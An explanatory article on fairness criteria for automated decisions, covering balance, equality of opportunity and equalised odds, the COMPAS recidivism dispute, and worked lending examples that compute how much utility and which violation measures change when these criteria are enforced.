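# Balance and equality of opportunity as fairness criteria: what it costs in utility to enforce them in automated decisions

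## What problem do balance and equality of opportunity address?

Balance and equality of opportunity are fairness criteria for decisions that rest on predictions about people, such as whether to grant a loan or release a defendant before trial. Both compare people whose true outcome is the same. Equality of opportunity requires that applicants who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one whatever group they belong to, and balance extends the comparison to those who would default. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) introduced balance, and *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced equality of opportunity. A decision maker who enforces either criterion usually loses some utility, such as profit on loans. One can calculate this loss given the population and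 the value of each kind of decision.

### From a score to a decision

Automated decisions of this kind usually begin with a statistical model that turns the facts on file about a person (their *features*) into a *score*. The score estimates the probability that the person belongs to the *positive class*, the people who truly have the outcome that the model predicts. Everyone else belongs to the negative class. In lending, the positive class is usually the applicants who would repay. In a bail court, it is usually the defendants who would be arrested again, so "positive" doesn't mean good. When the decision is made, nobody knows who belongs to which class.

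The second step is a *decision rule*, which maps what the decision maker knows about a person to a decision, or to a probability of each decision if the rule is randomized. The most common kind is a threshold. For example, a lender that uses FICO scores, the standard American credit scores, can approve everyone above a threshold and refuse the rest. If it lowers the threshold, it approves more people who will repay and also more who will default.

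Two rates describe how a rule treats the two classes. The *true positive rate* is the share of the positive class that receives the positive decision (the loan, or the "high risk" label), and the *false positive rate* is the share of the negative class that receives the same decision. Anyone who later learns the true outcomes can compute both rates for each *group*, meaning people who share a characteristic such as race or sex. Groups differ in their *base rate*, the share of the group that belongs to the positive class, and this difference causes most of the difficulty in this subject.

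### The COMPAS dispute

In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a widely used criminal risk score, was biased against black defendants. The score, a product of the company Northpointe, runs from 1 to 10 and draws on more than 100 factors, but race is not one of them. Broward County in Florida used it mainly in deciding whether to release defendants before trial.

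The reporters' method, which ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* sets out, was simple. They obtained the county's scores for 2013 and 2014, matched them by name and date of birth to court records, and checked who had faced a new charge within two years. They counted a score of 5 or more, which Northpointe calls "medium" or "high", as a prediction of reoffending. Their counts give these rates:

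| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate of reoffending | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| False positive rate (scored 5 or more, did not reoffend) | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| True positive rate (scored 5 or more, did reoffend) | 72.0% | 52.3% |
| Share of those scoring 5 or more who reoffended | 63.0% | 59.1% |

ProPublica's complaint concerned the third and fourth rows. Among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to be labelled higher-risk. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were more often labelled lower-risk. Northpointe's defence concerned the last row, where the label was about equally reliable for both races. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calls that property predictive parity. She also cites a second criticism of ProPublica's analysis,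 by Flores and colleagues, who argued that the right test was calibration and that COMPAS passed it.

*Calibration within groups* means that, in each group, a share s of the people who receive score s belong to the positive class. COMPAS scores are not probabilities, so the critics could only check a looser version, that a given score goes with the same rate of reoffending in each group. This version roughly holds. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2016) reported in a newspaper article, *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased*, that 60% of white defendants with a score of seven reoffended, against 61% of black defendants.

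The two sides mostly agreed about the numbers but disagreed about which of them measured fairness. Kleinberg and colleagues interpreted the dispute as one between balance and calibration, and proved that no score can have both properties outside special cases. One argument for calibration is that if a score of seven meant different things for white and black defendants, a judge would have a reason to take race into account when reading it. Balance also has a case, since the people in the higher-scoring group who did not reoffend had done nothing to earn their higher scores. In *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*, Srebro told ProPublica that unless error rates are equal, one group ends up "paying the price for the uncertainty" of the algorithm.

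Many later papers use this dataset, which has a known fault. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the reporters dropped people observed for less than two years, but only if those people had not reoffended. The file therefore has 998 too many reoffenders, and its overall reoffending rate is 45.1% instead of about 36.2%. This distorts the base rates and the last row of the table. It does not affect the false positive rates, which involve only people who did not reoffend, and it barely changes the true positive rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. The data also record arrests, not crimes, so if the police arrest black offenders more readily than white ones, the "true outcome" in all these figures is itself skewed.

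### Why not simply equalise the decisions?

*Demographic parity* is an older, simpler criterion that needs less information. It requires equal rates of positive decisions across groups, regardless of outcomes. A lender meets it by approving the same percentage of applicants from each group.

Hardt and colleagues take two objections to demographic parity from earlier work by Dwork and others. First, it allows a lender to choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the approval rates match. This could happen without ill will if the lender had little data on the second group. Second, it rules out perfect decisions whenever base rates differ, because a lender who approved exactly the people who would repay would approve a larger share of the group with the higher base rate. Balance and equality of opportunity avoid the second objection because they compare people with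 the same outcome, and a perfect predictor gives loans to all repayers and no defaulters in every group. They also leave less room for carelessness, since random approvals in one group would generally lower its true positive rate. However, checking whether a rule meets these criteria requires knowing the true outcomes or a good proxy for them.

### The rule with the highest expected utility

To measure how much a decision maker loses by enforcing a fairness criterion, we need to know how well they could do without it. The usual measure is *expected utility*, the average value of decisions to the decision maker, given a specified gain or loss for each combination of decision and outcome.

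Suppose a lender gains G on a loan that the borrower repays, loses L on a default, and neither gains nor loses by refusing. For an applicant who will repay with probability p, the expected value of approval is

p × G − (1 − p) × L.

Approving an applicant has positive expected value exactly when p, the probability of repayment, is greater than L / (G + L), where G is the gain from a repaid loan and L is the loss from a default. If one approval has no effect on the value of another, the lender maximizes total expected value by approving every applicant above this threshold. The threshold is the same for everyone because it doesn't depend on group membership. It is 0.5 if a default costs as much as a repaid loan earns, and 0.8 if a default costs four times as much.

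The same reasoning covers bail. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, count the benefit of detention as crimes prevented and write c for the cost of detaining one person, in the same units. The best rule then detains a defendant when the probability of a violent crime is at least c. If the court can detain only a fixed number of people, the threshold moves but there is still only one. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, allow all four combinations of decision and outcome to have their own value. Their threshold is the amount at stake in getting a negative-class person right, divided by that amount plus the corresponding amount for a positive-class person. (The stake is the benefit of the right decision plus the cost of the wrong one.)

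The derivation assumes that the score is close to the true probability, that gains and losses are the same for every person, and that the decision maker cares only about the average result. Corbett-Davies and Goel discuss what happens when these assumptions fail. For instance, if detention did more social harm to members of one group, different thresholds for different groups could be optimal even for someone with no interest in fairness criteria.

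Where the assumptions do hold, a single threshold can be defended on grounds of fairness as well as profit, because everyone faces the same standard. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) points out that it is also the best rule for the decision maker within each group taken separately, since the threshold does not depend on who else is in the pool.

### A lending example

In an invented example, a lender has 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B. It uses the information it has to sort them into three cells, and everyone in a cell has the same probability of repaying, whichever group they come from. A repaid loan is worth +1 to the lender and a default is worth −1.

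| Repayment probability | Applicants in A | Applicants in B | Expected gain per loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20 | 50 | −0.6 |
| 0.6 | 30 | 30 | +0.2 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 20 | +0.8 |

The threshold is 0.5, so the lender approves the two upper cells and refuses the lowest. The middle cell contributes 60 × 0.2 = 12 and the top cell 70 × 0.8 = 56, for a total of 68. Approving everyone would earn 26, and approving the top cell alone would earn 56.

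In A the expected number of repayers is 4 + 18 + 45 = 67, which leaves 33 defaulters. In B it is 10 + 18 + 18 = 46, which leaves 54. The best rule treats them as follows:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 67% | 46% |
| Share of all applicants who get a loan | 80% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 63 of 67 (94.0%) | 36 of 46 (78.3%) |
| False positive rate | 17 of 33 (51.5%) | 14 of 54 (25.9%) |
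| Share of approved applicants who repay | 63 of 80 (78.8%) | 36 of 50 (72.0%) |
| Lender's expected earnings | 46 | 22 |

The score in this example is perfectly calibrated, since a score of 0.6 corresponds to a 60% probability in both groups. Yet an applicant from B who would repay has a 21.7% chance of being refused, compared with 6.0% for one from A. Among applicants who would default, those from A get loans about twice as often as those from B. ProPublica found the same pattern, except that the positive decision here is a loan, which people want.

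The gap arises even though the lender ignores group, because a larger share of B's repayers are in the lowest cell, ten of 46 compared with four of A's 67. The lender cannot tell B's ten apart from the 40 defaulters from their group in the same cell. It refuses everyone in the cell, regardless of group, and so turns away a larger share of B's good borrowers. The pattern is reversed among defaulters. A larger share of A's look like good borrowers, and more than half of A's defaulters are in cells where most people repay.

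Hiding the group label from the lender would change nothing, because the rule never used it. The cells already reveal much about group membership, since 50 of the 70 people in the top cell come from A and 50 of the 70 in the bottom cell come from B. Hardt and colleagues call such overlaps redundant encodings and say they are why leaving out protected attributes does not prevent discrimination. An example from Broward County is prior arrests, which predict reoffending and were more common among black defendants.

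Error rates can differ between groups even when base rates are equal. Corbett-Davies and colleagues simulated two populations with the same average risk, one of which had more people at the high-risk end, and a single threshold still produced different false positive rates. The difference depends on how each group's probabilities are spread out on either side of the threshold. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. An error rate averages over everyone in a class, including people far from the threshold, so it can differ between groups even though applicants at the margin face the same standard.

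The gap also depends on the threshold. If a default cost the lender four times what a repaid loan earns, only the top cell would qualify. The true positive rates would then be 67.2% in A and 39.1% in B, a gap of 28 points, compared with 16 under the original payoffs. With the original payoffs, any other rule would earn less than 68, because it would refuse some people on whom the lender expects to gain or lend to some on whom it expects to lose. Closing the gap requires at least one of these changes.

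## What does balance require, and how is it related to equality of opportunity?

The lender's best rule violates both criteria, since it favours A among both repayers and defaulters. How the criteria relate depends on which version of balance one uses. Kleinberg and colleagues defined balance for scores, and others later restated it for decisions. The two versions agree in the simplest case but not in general.

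### Balance of scores

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the decision maker knows, for each combination of features, what share of the people who have it belong to the positive class. A *risk assignment* sorts people into bins by their features, possibly with some randomness, and gives everyone in a bin the same score. They then state two conditions:

- *Balance for the positive class*: people in the positive class have the same average score in each group.
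- *Balance for the negative class*: people in the negative class have the same average score in each group.

Together these make up *balance of scores*. In symbols, with s for the score, y for the true outcome (1 or 0) and E for an average, they are

E[s | y = 1, group A] = E[s | y = 1, group B]

E[s | y = 0, group A] = E[s | y = 0, group B].

The lender in the example can't tell who will repay, but it can still work out these averages, because it knows how many repayers to expect in each cell. Of A's 67 expected repayers, 4 score 0.2, 18 score 0.6 and 45 score 0.9, so their average is

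(4 × 0.2 + 18 × 0.6 + 45 × 0.9) / 67 = 0.778.

B's 46 expected repayers have an average score of 0.630. Among defaulters, the average is 0.452 in A and 0.315 in B. Applicants from A score higher on average whether or not they would repay, so the score fails both conditions.

Kleinberg and colleagues apply balance to online advertising as well as criminal justice. In advertising, a woman and a man who both in fact want to see an ad should get the same score. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, describe this as a principle of horizontal equity, which holds that people who are alike in the respect that matters for the decision should be treated alike. Since nobody knows the outcome in advance, a score can satisfy the principle only on average over each class.

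Balance still allows the groups' overall averages to differ. If repayers averaged 0.7 and defaulters 0.4 in both groups, the overall average would be 0.601 in A and 0.538 in B, because A has a larger share of repayers. When base rates differ, a balanced score gives the groups equal overall averages only if repayers and defaulters also have the same average score, even though the lender wants the score to tell them apart.

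### Equalised odds and equality of opportunity

Hardt and colleagues, who were working at the same time, started from predictions that serve as yes/no decisions. In their definition, a rule satisfies *equalised odds* if the decision and the group are independent given the true outcome. This means that once we know whether a person would repay, learning their group tells us nothing more about whether they got the loan. When the decision and the outcome each have two values, the definition comes to two equations:

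P(approved | would repay, group A) = P(approved | would repay, group B)

P(approved | would default, group A) = P(approved | would default, group B).

The equation for repayers requires equal true positive rates, and on its own it is *equality of opportunity*. The equation for defaulters requires equal false positive rates, which *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) calls *predictive equality*. The paper uses *separation*, a common name in recent work, for the general condition of independence given the outcome.

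Under equalised odds, a lender may approve more people from group A than from group B, but only to the extent that more people in A would repay. Hardt and colleagues argue that this encourages lenders to use features that predict repayment directly, and prevents them from using group membership as a stand-in for repayment. Equalised odds also penalises a model that works well only for the majority, because error rates must match across groups.

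They sometimes keep only the equation for repayers because the positive outcome is often the "advantaged" one, such as repaying a loan or deserving a promotion. People with that outcome should have the same chance of the benefit, and the criterion doesn't constrain decisions about anyone else. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) gives a similar reason, that we often care more about wrongly denying someone an opportunity than about giving one to someone who doesn't deserve it. The weaker condition also leaves the decision maker more freedom, so it typically reduces utility less.

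This reasoning depends on how one labels the outcomes. In the bail example, equal true positive rates would give future reoffenders the same chance of detention in each group, but detention is not an opportunity. The equivalent of the lending case is an equal chance of release for people who would not reoffend, which requires equal false positive rates. Anyone applying equality of opportunity must therefore first decide which outcome deserves the benefit. Equalised odds doesn't require this choice, because it covers both classes.

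A rule can satisfy any of these criteria and still be useless. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, describe an imaginary bank that uses a classifier to preselect mortgage applications. Among experienced workers, it selects 600 of the 2,000 who would repay on time and 1,200 of the 4,000 who would not. Among young workers, it selects 60 of 200 and 540 of 1,800. All four rates are 30%, so the bank meets equalised odds, but it would do just as well by drawing lots. Refusing everyone or approving everyone would also meet the criterion.

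### Balance as independence

Dimitrakakis, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Fairness*, restate balance as a property of decision rules. In their version, which can be called *balance of decisions*, a rule is balanced if

P(d, g | y) = P(d | y) × P(g | y)

for every decision d, group g and outcome y. The lending example shows how this works. There are 113 expected repayers, of whom 99 get loans and 67 belong to A. If decision and group were independent among repayers, we would expect 99 × 67 / 113 = 58.7 of them to be approved applicants from A. The actual number is 63, so the rule isn't balanced.

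If we divide both sides of the equation by P(g | y), we get

P(d | y, g) = P(d | y).

Balance of decisions requires that people with the same outcome have the same probability of each decision, whichever group they belong to. This is also the definition of equalised odds.

Dimitrakakis and colleagues say that their measure of balance generalises both equality of opportunity and the balance defined by Kleinberg and colleagues. For equality of opportunity, this is true in a loose sense. Balance implies equality of opportunity, which is the case where y is repayment and d is approval, but equality of opportunity does not imply balance. In the lending example, suppose the lender keeps its rule for A, and in B also lends to 72.5% of the lowest cell, chosen at random. It now approves 94.0% of repayers in both groups, so equality of opportunity holds. But it also approves about 80% of B's defaulters,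 compared with 51.5% of A's, so balance fails. Before the change, A's defaulters got loans more often than B's.

Balance contains equality of opportunity, but it isn't a generalisation in the usual mathematical sense, because equality of opportunity isn't a special case of it. When there are two decisions, two outcomes and two groups, balance becomes equalised odds, and equality of opportunity is only half of that requirement.

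Balance also applies to any finite number of decisions, outcomes and groups. For example, a lender might offer a loan at a low rate, offer one at a high rate, or refuse. Balance then requires that repayers in groups A and B receive the three decisions in the same proportions, and likewise for defaulters. With D decisions, Y outcomes and G groups, balance gives (D − 1) × Y × (G − 1) separate equations. The original lending example has two, and adding a third decision makes four. Hardt and colleagues' definition of equalised odds is just as broad, as they point out, so the wider scope is new only in comparison with equality of opportunity.

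The number of groups can grow quickly. In an experiment on the COMPAS data, Dimitrakakis and colleagues treat both sex and race as sensitive, which gives 12 combinations. With two decisions and two outcomes, exact balance would require 22 equations. Comparing combinations is useful because a rule can have equal error rates for men and women, and for black and white people, and still treat black women worse than everyone else. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026) discuss this problem in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, but note that many of the combined groups contain too few people to estimate their rates reliably.

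Equality of opportunity is harder to extend to more than two decisions. When a bank can only grant or refuse a loan, granting loans to 94% of repayers in each group means refusing 6% in each, so equal approval rates guarantee equal refusal rates. But suppose the bank sorts applicants into low, medium and high risk, and correctly classifies 80% of the truly low-risk applicants in both groups. It might put the remaining 20% in the medium tier if they come from group A and in the high tier if they come from group B. The misclassified applicants in group B would then be worse off, even though the rates of correct classification are equal.

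For this reason Grazioso and colleagues conclude that equality of opportunity has no direct counterpart when there are several classes, and they replace it with two conditions. *Diagonal equality* requires members of each class to be classified correctly at the same rate in every group, and the bank satisfies this for its low-risk applicants. *Off-diagonal equality* requires each kind of mistake to be equally common in every group, and the bank fails this. A rule that meets off-diagonal equality exactly must also satisfy equalised odds, because everyone in a class who isn't misclassified is classified correctly. Diagonal equality does not guarantee equalised odds when there are three or more classes.

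All of this concerns rules whose decisions are predictions of the outcome. Dimitrakakis and colleagues' definition also allows other decisions, such as interest rates, where no single decision is correct for a given outcome. Balance still makes sense for these decisions, but diagonal equality doesn't.

### Equal average scores and equal decisions

If a score can only be 0 or 1, it is already a decision. The average score of repayers is then the true positive rate, and the average score of defaulters is the false positive rate, so balance of scores is the same as equalised odds. *Fairness Metrics* (2020), following Pleiss and colleagues, therefore treats balance of scores as an extension of equalised odds to scores with more than two values.

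Dimitrakakis and colleagues' balance of decisions generalises Kleinberg and colleagues' condition in the sense that it applies the condition to a set of yes/no scores, one for each possible decision, instead of a single graded score. Each score equals 1 when its decision is made and 0 otherwise, so its average is the probability of that decision. Balance of decisions requires the average of every score to be the same across groups within each outcome class.

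For graded scores, equal averages are a weaker requirement than independence. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) points out that Kleinberg and colleagues' impossibility proof needs only equal averages within each class, whereas separation requires the whole distribution of scores to match, and therefore equal error rates at every threshold. Suppose that A's repayers all score 0.6, while half of B's score 0.3 and half score 0.9. Both groups' repayers average 0.6, so balance for the positive class holds. A lender with a threshold of 0.5 would approve all of A's repayers but only half of B's. With a threshold of 0.7, it would approve none of A's and half of B's.

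The average can hide this because it combines all thresholds. For a score between 0 and 1, the average score of a class equals the share of the class above the threshold, averaged over every threshold from 0 to 1. In this example, all of A's repayers are above any threshold below 0.6, and none are above a higher one. All of B's repayers are above any threshold below 0.3, and half are above any threshold between 0.3 and 0.9. The average score is therefore 0.6 in both groups. But a lender uses only one threshold, or a few, and equal averages don't guarantee that equal shares of repayers are above the ones it uses. For the same reason, a measure of imbalance based on average scores, like Elzayn and Goldin's, can be zero when equalised odds fails.

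Hardt and colleagues note that if a score is independent of group given the outcome, then so is any decision that depends on the score alone, whatever the threshold. Such a score also has the same average across groups in each class, so it meets Kleinberg and colleagues' conditions. But checking independence takes more work than comparing averages. In the lending example, which has only three score values, comparing the groups at one threshold between 0.2 and 0.6 and another between 0.6 and 0.9 is enough. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that no finite number of thresholds is enough when a score can take infinitely many values.

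Equal decisions don't guarantee equal average scores. If A's repayers all scored 0.9 and B's all scored 0.6, a threshold of 0.5 would approve them all. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) gives a hiring example in which a threshold of 5 satisfies equality of opportunity, but the women who should be hired average 7.1 and the men 4.7. Among candidates who should not be hired, women average 5.3 and men 2.8.

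Whether balance of scores or balance of decisions matters depends on who uses the score. A judge who reads a risk score and then uses discretion may treat a 5 differently from a 7, so balance of scores is relevant. A lender with a fixed cut-off affects applicants only through its decisions. The lender's gains and losses also come from those decisions, so the utility lost by enforcing fairness depends on balance of decisions.

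### What the criteria leave out

To check equalised odds or equality of opportunity in the lending example, one needs only eight numbers:

| | Would repay, approved | Would repay, refused | Would default, approved | Would default, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 63 | 4 | 17 | 16 |
| Group B | 36 | 10 | 14 | 40 |

Dividing these numbers by 200 gives the *joint distribution* of decision, outcome and group, which is the probability of each combination of the three. Hardt and colleagues call a criterion *oblivious* if it depends only on this distribution. For a criterion about scores, the score replaces the decision. What the features mean, how the model works and why the groups differ don't affect whether an oblivious criterion is met.

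One advantage is that outsiders can test a system without access to its formula, as ProPublica did with COMPAS. However, the need for true outcomes can be a serious obstacle. In Bargh and colleagues' mortgage example, it could take ten years to find out who has repaid on time. They note that many legal and professional frameworks rely on demographic parity because it doesn't require true outcomes. A lender also never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid, so the two "refused" columns can be filled in here only because the example states the repayment probability in every cell.

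The main drawback is that very different situations can have the same joint distribution. Hardt and colleagues show this with two scenarios. Both have two equally large groups, labelled +1 and −1, and an outcome of +1 for people who repay and −1 for people who default. In both, 88.1% of group +1 and 11.9% of group −1 would repay.

In Scenario I, the lender knows two things about each applicant. The first is a marker of group membership, such as the languages spoken at home or a great-great-grandfather's profession, which takes the value +1 or −1. It doesn't help predict repayment once group membership is known. The second is a feature such as financial activity, which equals the outcome plus normally distributed noise (mean 0, standard deviation 1) and is related to group only through the outcome. The most accurate score is the sum of the two, so it moves people up or down according to their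 group. Financial activity alone is less accurate, but it satisfies equalised odds.

In Scenario II, the lender knows each applicant's wealth, w. The probability of repayment is 1 / (1 + e^(−2w)) regardless of group, and the groups differ only in how much wealth their members have. The most accurate score is wealth itself, which fails equalised odds even though it doesn't seem discriminatory. To satisfy equalised odds, the lender has to subtract the group label from wealth, which lowers every score in group +1 by one and raises every score in group −1 by one.

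Hardt and colleagues choose the distribution of wealth in each group so that the two scenarios have the same joint distribution of group, outcome, most accurate score and corrected score. For example, a lender that gains as much from a repaid loan as it loses on a default approves everyone whose most accurate score is above zero. In both scenarios, it approves 97.7% of repayers and 50% of defaulters in group +1, and 50% of repayers and 2.3% of defaulters in group −1. An auditor with these figures could not tell whether the lender was scoring people by ancestry or by wealth.

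The correction also has a different effect in each scenario. In Scenario I, it stops the lender from using ancestry. In Scenario II, it can make the lender treat applicants differently even when they are equally likely to repay. For example, two applicants with wealth of 0.5, one from each group, both have a 73.1% chance of repaying. Their corrected scores are −0.5 for group +1 and 1.5 for group −1, so with a threshold of zero the lender refuses the first and approves the second. Hardt and colleagues call this a form of "corrective discrimination".

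Access to the features isn't enough to determine which causal account is correct. One can construct a single dataset with all three features, in which wealth equals the group marker plus financial activity, that fits both accounts equally well. Choosing between them requires outside knowledge about the causes of repayment. Hardt and colleagues accept that their criteria cannot prove a rule fair or unfair, and recommend using them to find possible problems that deserve a closer look. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017) starts from this result and proposes that fairness analyses reason explicitly about causes.

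Causal assumptions also help predict when a rule will be balanced without any correction. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) compares several causal structures and finds only one that guarantees separation. In that structure, the features depend on group only through the outcome, as financial activity does in Scenario I. The guarantee holds only if the prediction ignores group. The lending example doesn't have this structure, since A's repayers and B's repayers are spread differently over the three cells.

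## How is a departure from balance turned into a number?

The lender's best rule isn't balanced. To weigh fairness against profit, the lender also needs to measure how much fairness it would gain by changing the rule. It can do this with a *fairness violation*, a number that is zero when a rule meets the criterion and grows as the rule departs from it. Researchers use several such numbers, and which of two rules counts as fairer can depend on the one used.

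### The general formula

Dimitrakakis and colleagues start from the equation that defines balance, P(d, g | y) = P(d | y) × P(g | y). For each combination of decision d, group g and outcome y, they take the absolute difference between the two sides and raise it to a power p. They then add up the results:

F = Σ |P(d, g | y) − P(d | y) × P(g | y)|^p

Their full definition also averages F over all the populations the decision maker considers possible, but when the population is known, there is only one. They call a rule balanced to level α if F is at most α^p.

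F is zero exactly when the rule is balanced. Without the absolute values, the differences would always cancel when p = 1, because if too many of the approved repayers come from A, then too few of the refused repayers do.

### Two groups and two decisions

With two groups, two decisions and p = 1, the formula becomes much simpler. Let a be the approval rate of A's repayers and b that of B's. The approval rate of all repayers is the average of a and b, weighted by each group's share of repayers:

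P(approved | y) = P(A | y) × a + P(B | y) × b

The difference for approved repayers from A is therefore

P(approved, A | y) − P(approved | y) × P(A | y) = P(A | y) × (a − P(approved | y)) = P(A | y) × P(B | y) × (a − b).

The last step uses the fact that the two shares add up to 1. (Statisticians call the result the covariance of approval and membership of A.) The other three differences among repayers have the same size, because an excess of approved people from A implies an equal shortage of approved people from B, an equal shortage of refused people from A, and an equal excess of refused people from B. The same holds among defaulters, so

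F = 4 × Σ P(A | y) × P(B | y) × (gap in approval rates within class y).

For the lender's best rule, this gives:

| | Repayers | Defaulters |
|---|---|---|
| Share from A | 67 of 113 (0.593) | 33 of 87 (0.379) |
| Share from B | 46 of 113 (0.407) | 54 of 87 (0.621) |
| 4 × product of the shares | 0.965 | 0.942 |
| Gap in approval rates | 0.158 | 0.256 |
| Contribution to F | 0.152 | 0.241 |

The total is 0.393. The 0.152 from repayers measures the departure from equality of opportunity, since it is zero when true positive rates are equal. More than half of the total comes from defaulters, whom equality of opportunity ignores. If the lender equalises true positive rates by lending to 72.5% of B's lowest cell, as in the earlier example, the repayers' part falls to zero but the defaulters' part rises to 0.265. F doesn't show that the rule now favours B's defaulters instead of A's.

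F can be at most 2 in this setting. It reaches 2 only when both classes are split equally between the groups and the rule approves everyone in one group and nobody in the other. ProPublica's figures for black and white defendants give an F of about 0.39, almost the same as in the lending example.

One can also express F as a number of people. The best rule approves 63 of A's repayers, 4.3 more than independence would give. Dividing 4.3 by 113 and multiplying by four gives the 0.152 in the table.

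Each cell of applicants that the lender approves either adds to this excess or reduces it. A has 7.6 more repayers in the top cell than its share of all repayers would imply, 3.3 fewer in the middle cell and 4.3 fewer in the lowest. Among defaulters, A has 2.3 too many in the top cell, 2.9 too many in the middle and 5.2 too few in the lowest. Approving the middle cell as well as the top one therefore moves the lender closer to balance among repayers, where the excess falls from 7.6 to 4.3, but further from balance among defaulters, where it rises from 2.3 to 5.2.

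### How much do small groups count?

The shares P(A | y) and P(B | y) act as weights. If one group makes up 1% of an outcome class, the factor is 4 × 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.04. A rule that refused everyone in that group and approved everyone else would have a gap of 100 points but add only about 0.04 to F, the same as a gap of four points between two groups of equal size.

Borrowing a cut-off from another measure is therefore risky. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) follows a common research convention and treats a difference of less than 0.1 between groups' rates of positive predictions as broadly acceptable. If the same cut-off were applied to F, the total exclusion of a small group would count as acceptable.

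The main argument for such weights is statistical. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) want to protect a very large number of subgroups, including combinations such as black women. But an imperfect rule can't have equal rates for every conceivable subgroup, because the people it misclassifies are themselves a subgroup that it treats badly. The rates of tiny subgroups are also impossible to estimate reliably.

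Kearns and colleagues therefore multiply the gap between a group's false positive rate and the overall rate by the share of the population that is both in the group and in the negative class. They require this product to stay below a limit for every group. In the lending example, the product is 0.026 for each group, which is one of the defaulters' four differences in F (0.060) multiplied by the share of all applicants who would default (0.435). Kearns and colleagues prove that a large enough sample gives accurate estimates of the product for all groups at once, however small some of them are.

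In *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, Molina and Loiseau (2022) object that weighting groups by size permits very unfair treatment of tiny groups, who may be the people most in need of protection. They prefer to look at the worst-treated group, whatever its size, but admit that this is hard to measure. Ten yes/no attributes produce 1,024 groups, some of which may have no members in the data.

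They illustrate the problem with 991 groups, one containing 1% of the population and the others 0.1% each. One rule approves everyone in the largest group and half of each small group. Another approves everyone in the largest group and in 495 of the small ones, and nobody in the other 495. Under the first rule, 99% of people belong to groups whose approval rate is half a percentage point from the average. Under the second, everyone's group is about 50 points away. Yet the largest weighted gap is 0.005 in both cases, because it comes from the 1% group, where both rules approve everyone.

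The example concerns approval rates regardless of outcome, but the arithmetic is the same within one outcome class. There, F with p = 1 would rise from 0.02 to 1.00, because it adds the terms for all groups instead of taking the largest. F can therefore detect the mistreatment of many small groups, though it still gives little weight to the mistreatment of a single one.

### What does the exponent change?

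With p = 1, halving every gap halves F. With p = 2, it divides F by four, and large gaps count for more relative to small ones, so the choice of p can change which rule looks fairer.

Suppose the lender considers a stricter rule that approves only the top cell. Its expected earnings would fall from 68 to 56. The repayers' part of F would be 0.271 and the defaulters' part 0.108, for a total of 0.378. With p = 1, the strict rule is therefore slightly more balanced than the lender's best rule, which scores 0.393. With p = 2 the order reverses, and the strict rule scores 0.0212 while the best rule scores 0.0203. This happens because most of the strict rule's imbalance is among repayers, and squaring penalises this concentration.

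Dimitrakakis and colleagues do not use one formula consistently. Their definition adds up the differences, each raised to the power p, as above. The formula in their algorithm section instead adds these powers over decisions for each outcome and group, takes the p-th root to get a p-norm, and then sums the norms. The gradient in their supplement uses squared differences without the root, which matches the definition with p = 2.

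The definition and the algorithm's formula agree when p = 1. When p = 2, the algorithm's formula gives 0.278 for the best rule and 0.268 for the strict one, so the strict rule again has the smaller violation. All the versions are zero for the same rules, so the choice between them matters only if partial balance is acceptable. In that case, a reported violation of 0.02 or 0.28 means little unless the reader knows which formula produced it.

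### Gaps and ratios

Most studies use simpler measures than F. For equality of opportunity, the obvious one is the difference in true positive rates. For equalised odds, one can take the larger of the two gaps, in true positive rates and in false positive rates. Ratios are another option. The lender's two rules compare as follows:

| Measure | Best rule (two upper cells) | Strict rule (top cell only) | Fairer rule |
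|---|---|---|---|
| F with p = 1 | 0.393 | 0.378 | Strict |
| F with p = 2 | 0.0203 | 0.0212 | Best |
| Gap in true positive rates | 15.8 points | 28.0 points | Best |
| Larger of the two gaps | 25.6 points | 28.0 points | Best |
| Approval rate of B's repayers divided by A's | 0.83 | 0.58 | Best |
| Refusal rate of B's repayers divided by A's | 3.64 | 1.85 | Strict |

The last two rows describe the same repayers under the same rules, but the ratio depends on whether it compares approvals or refusals. The size of a difference is the same for both, because a gap of 15.8 points in approvals is also a gap of 15.8 points in refusals. Researchers often use 0.8 as the lowest acceptable ratio for a desirable decision. The best rule would pass by that standard, although it refuses B's good borrowers 3.6 times as often as A's. Whether a high ratio is good or bad for a group also depends on what the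 model predicts. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* points out that a ratio above 1 is the bad sign for a group when a lending model predicts default.

Than (2026), in *No-Free-Fairness*, argues for ratios because a difference can hide disproportionate harm when errors are rare. Error rates of 1% and 3% differ by two points, as do 41% and 43%, but in the first case one group has three times the other's error rate. When the smaller rate is near zero, a trivial change in it can double the ratio, so Than sets a floor on the denominator. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), which compares face-verification errors across several groups, also divides the worst group's rate by the geometric mean of all groups' rates, which is steadier than dividing by the lowest rate.

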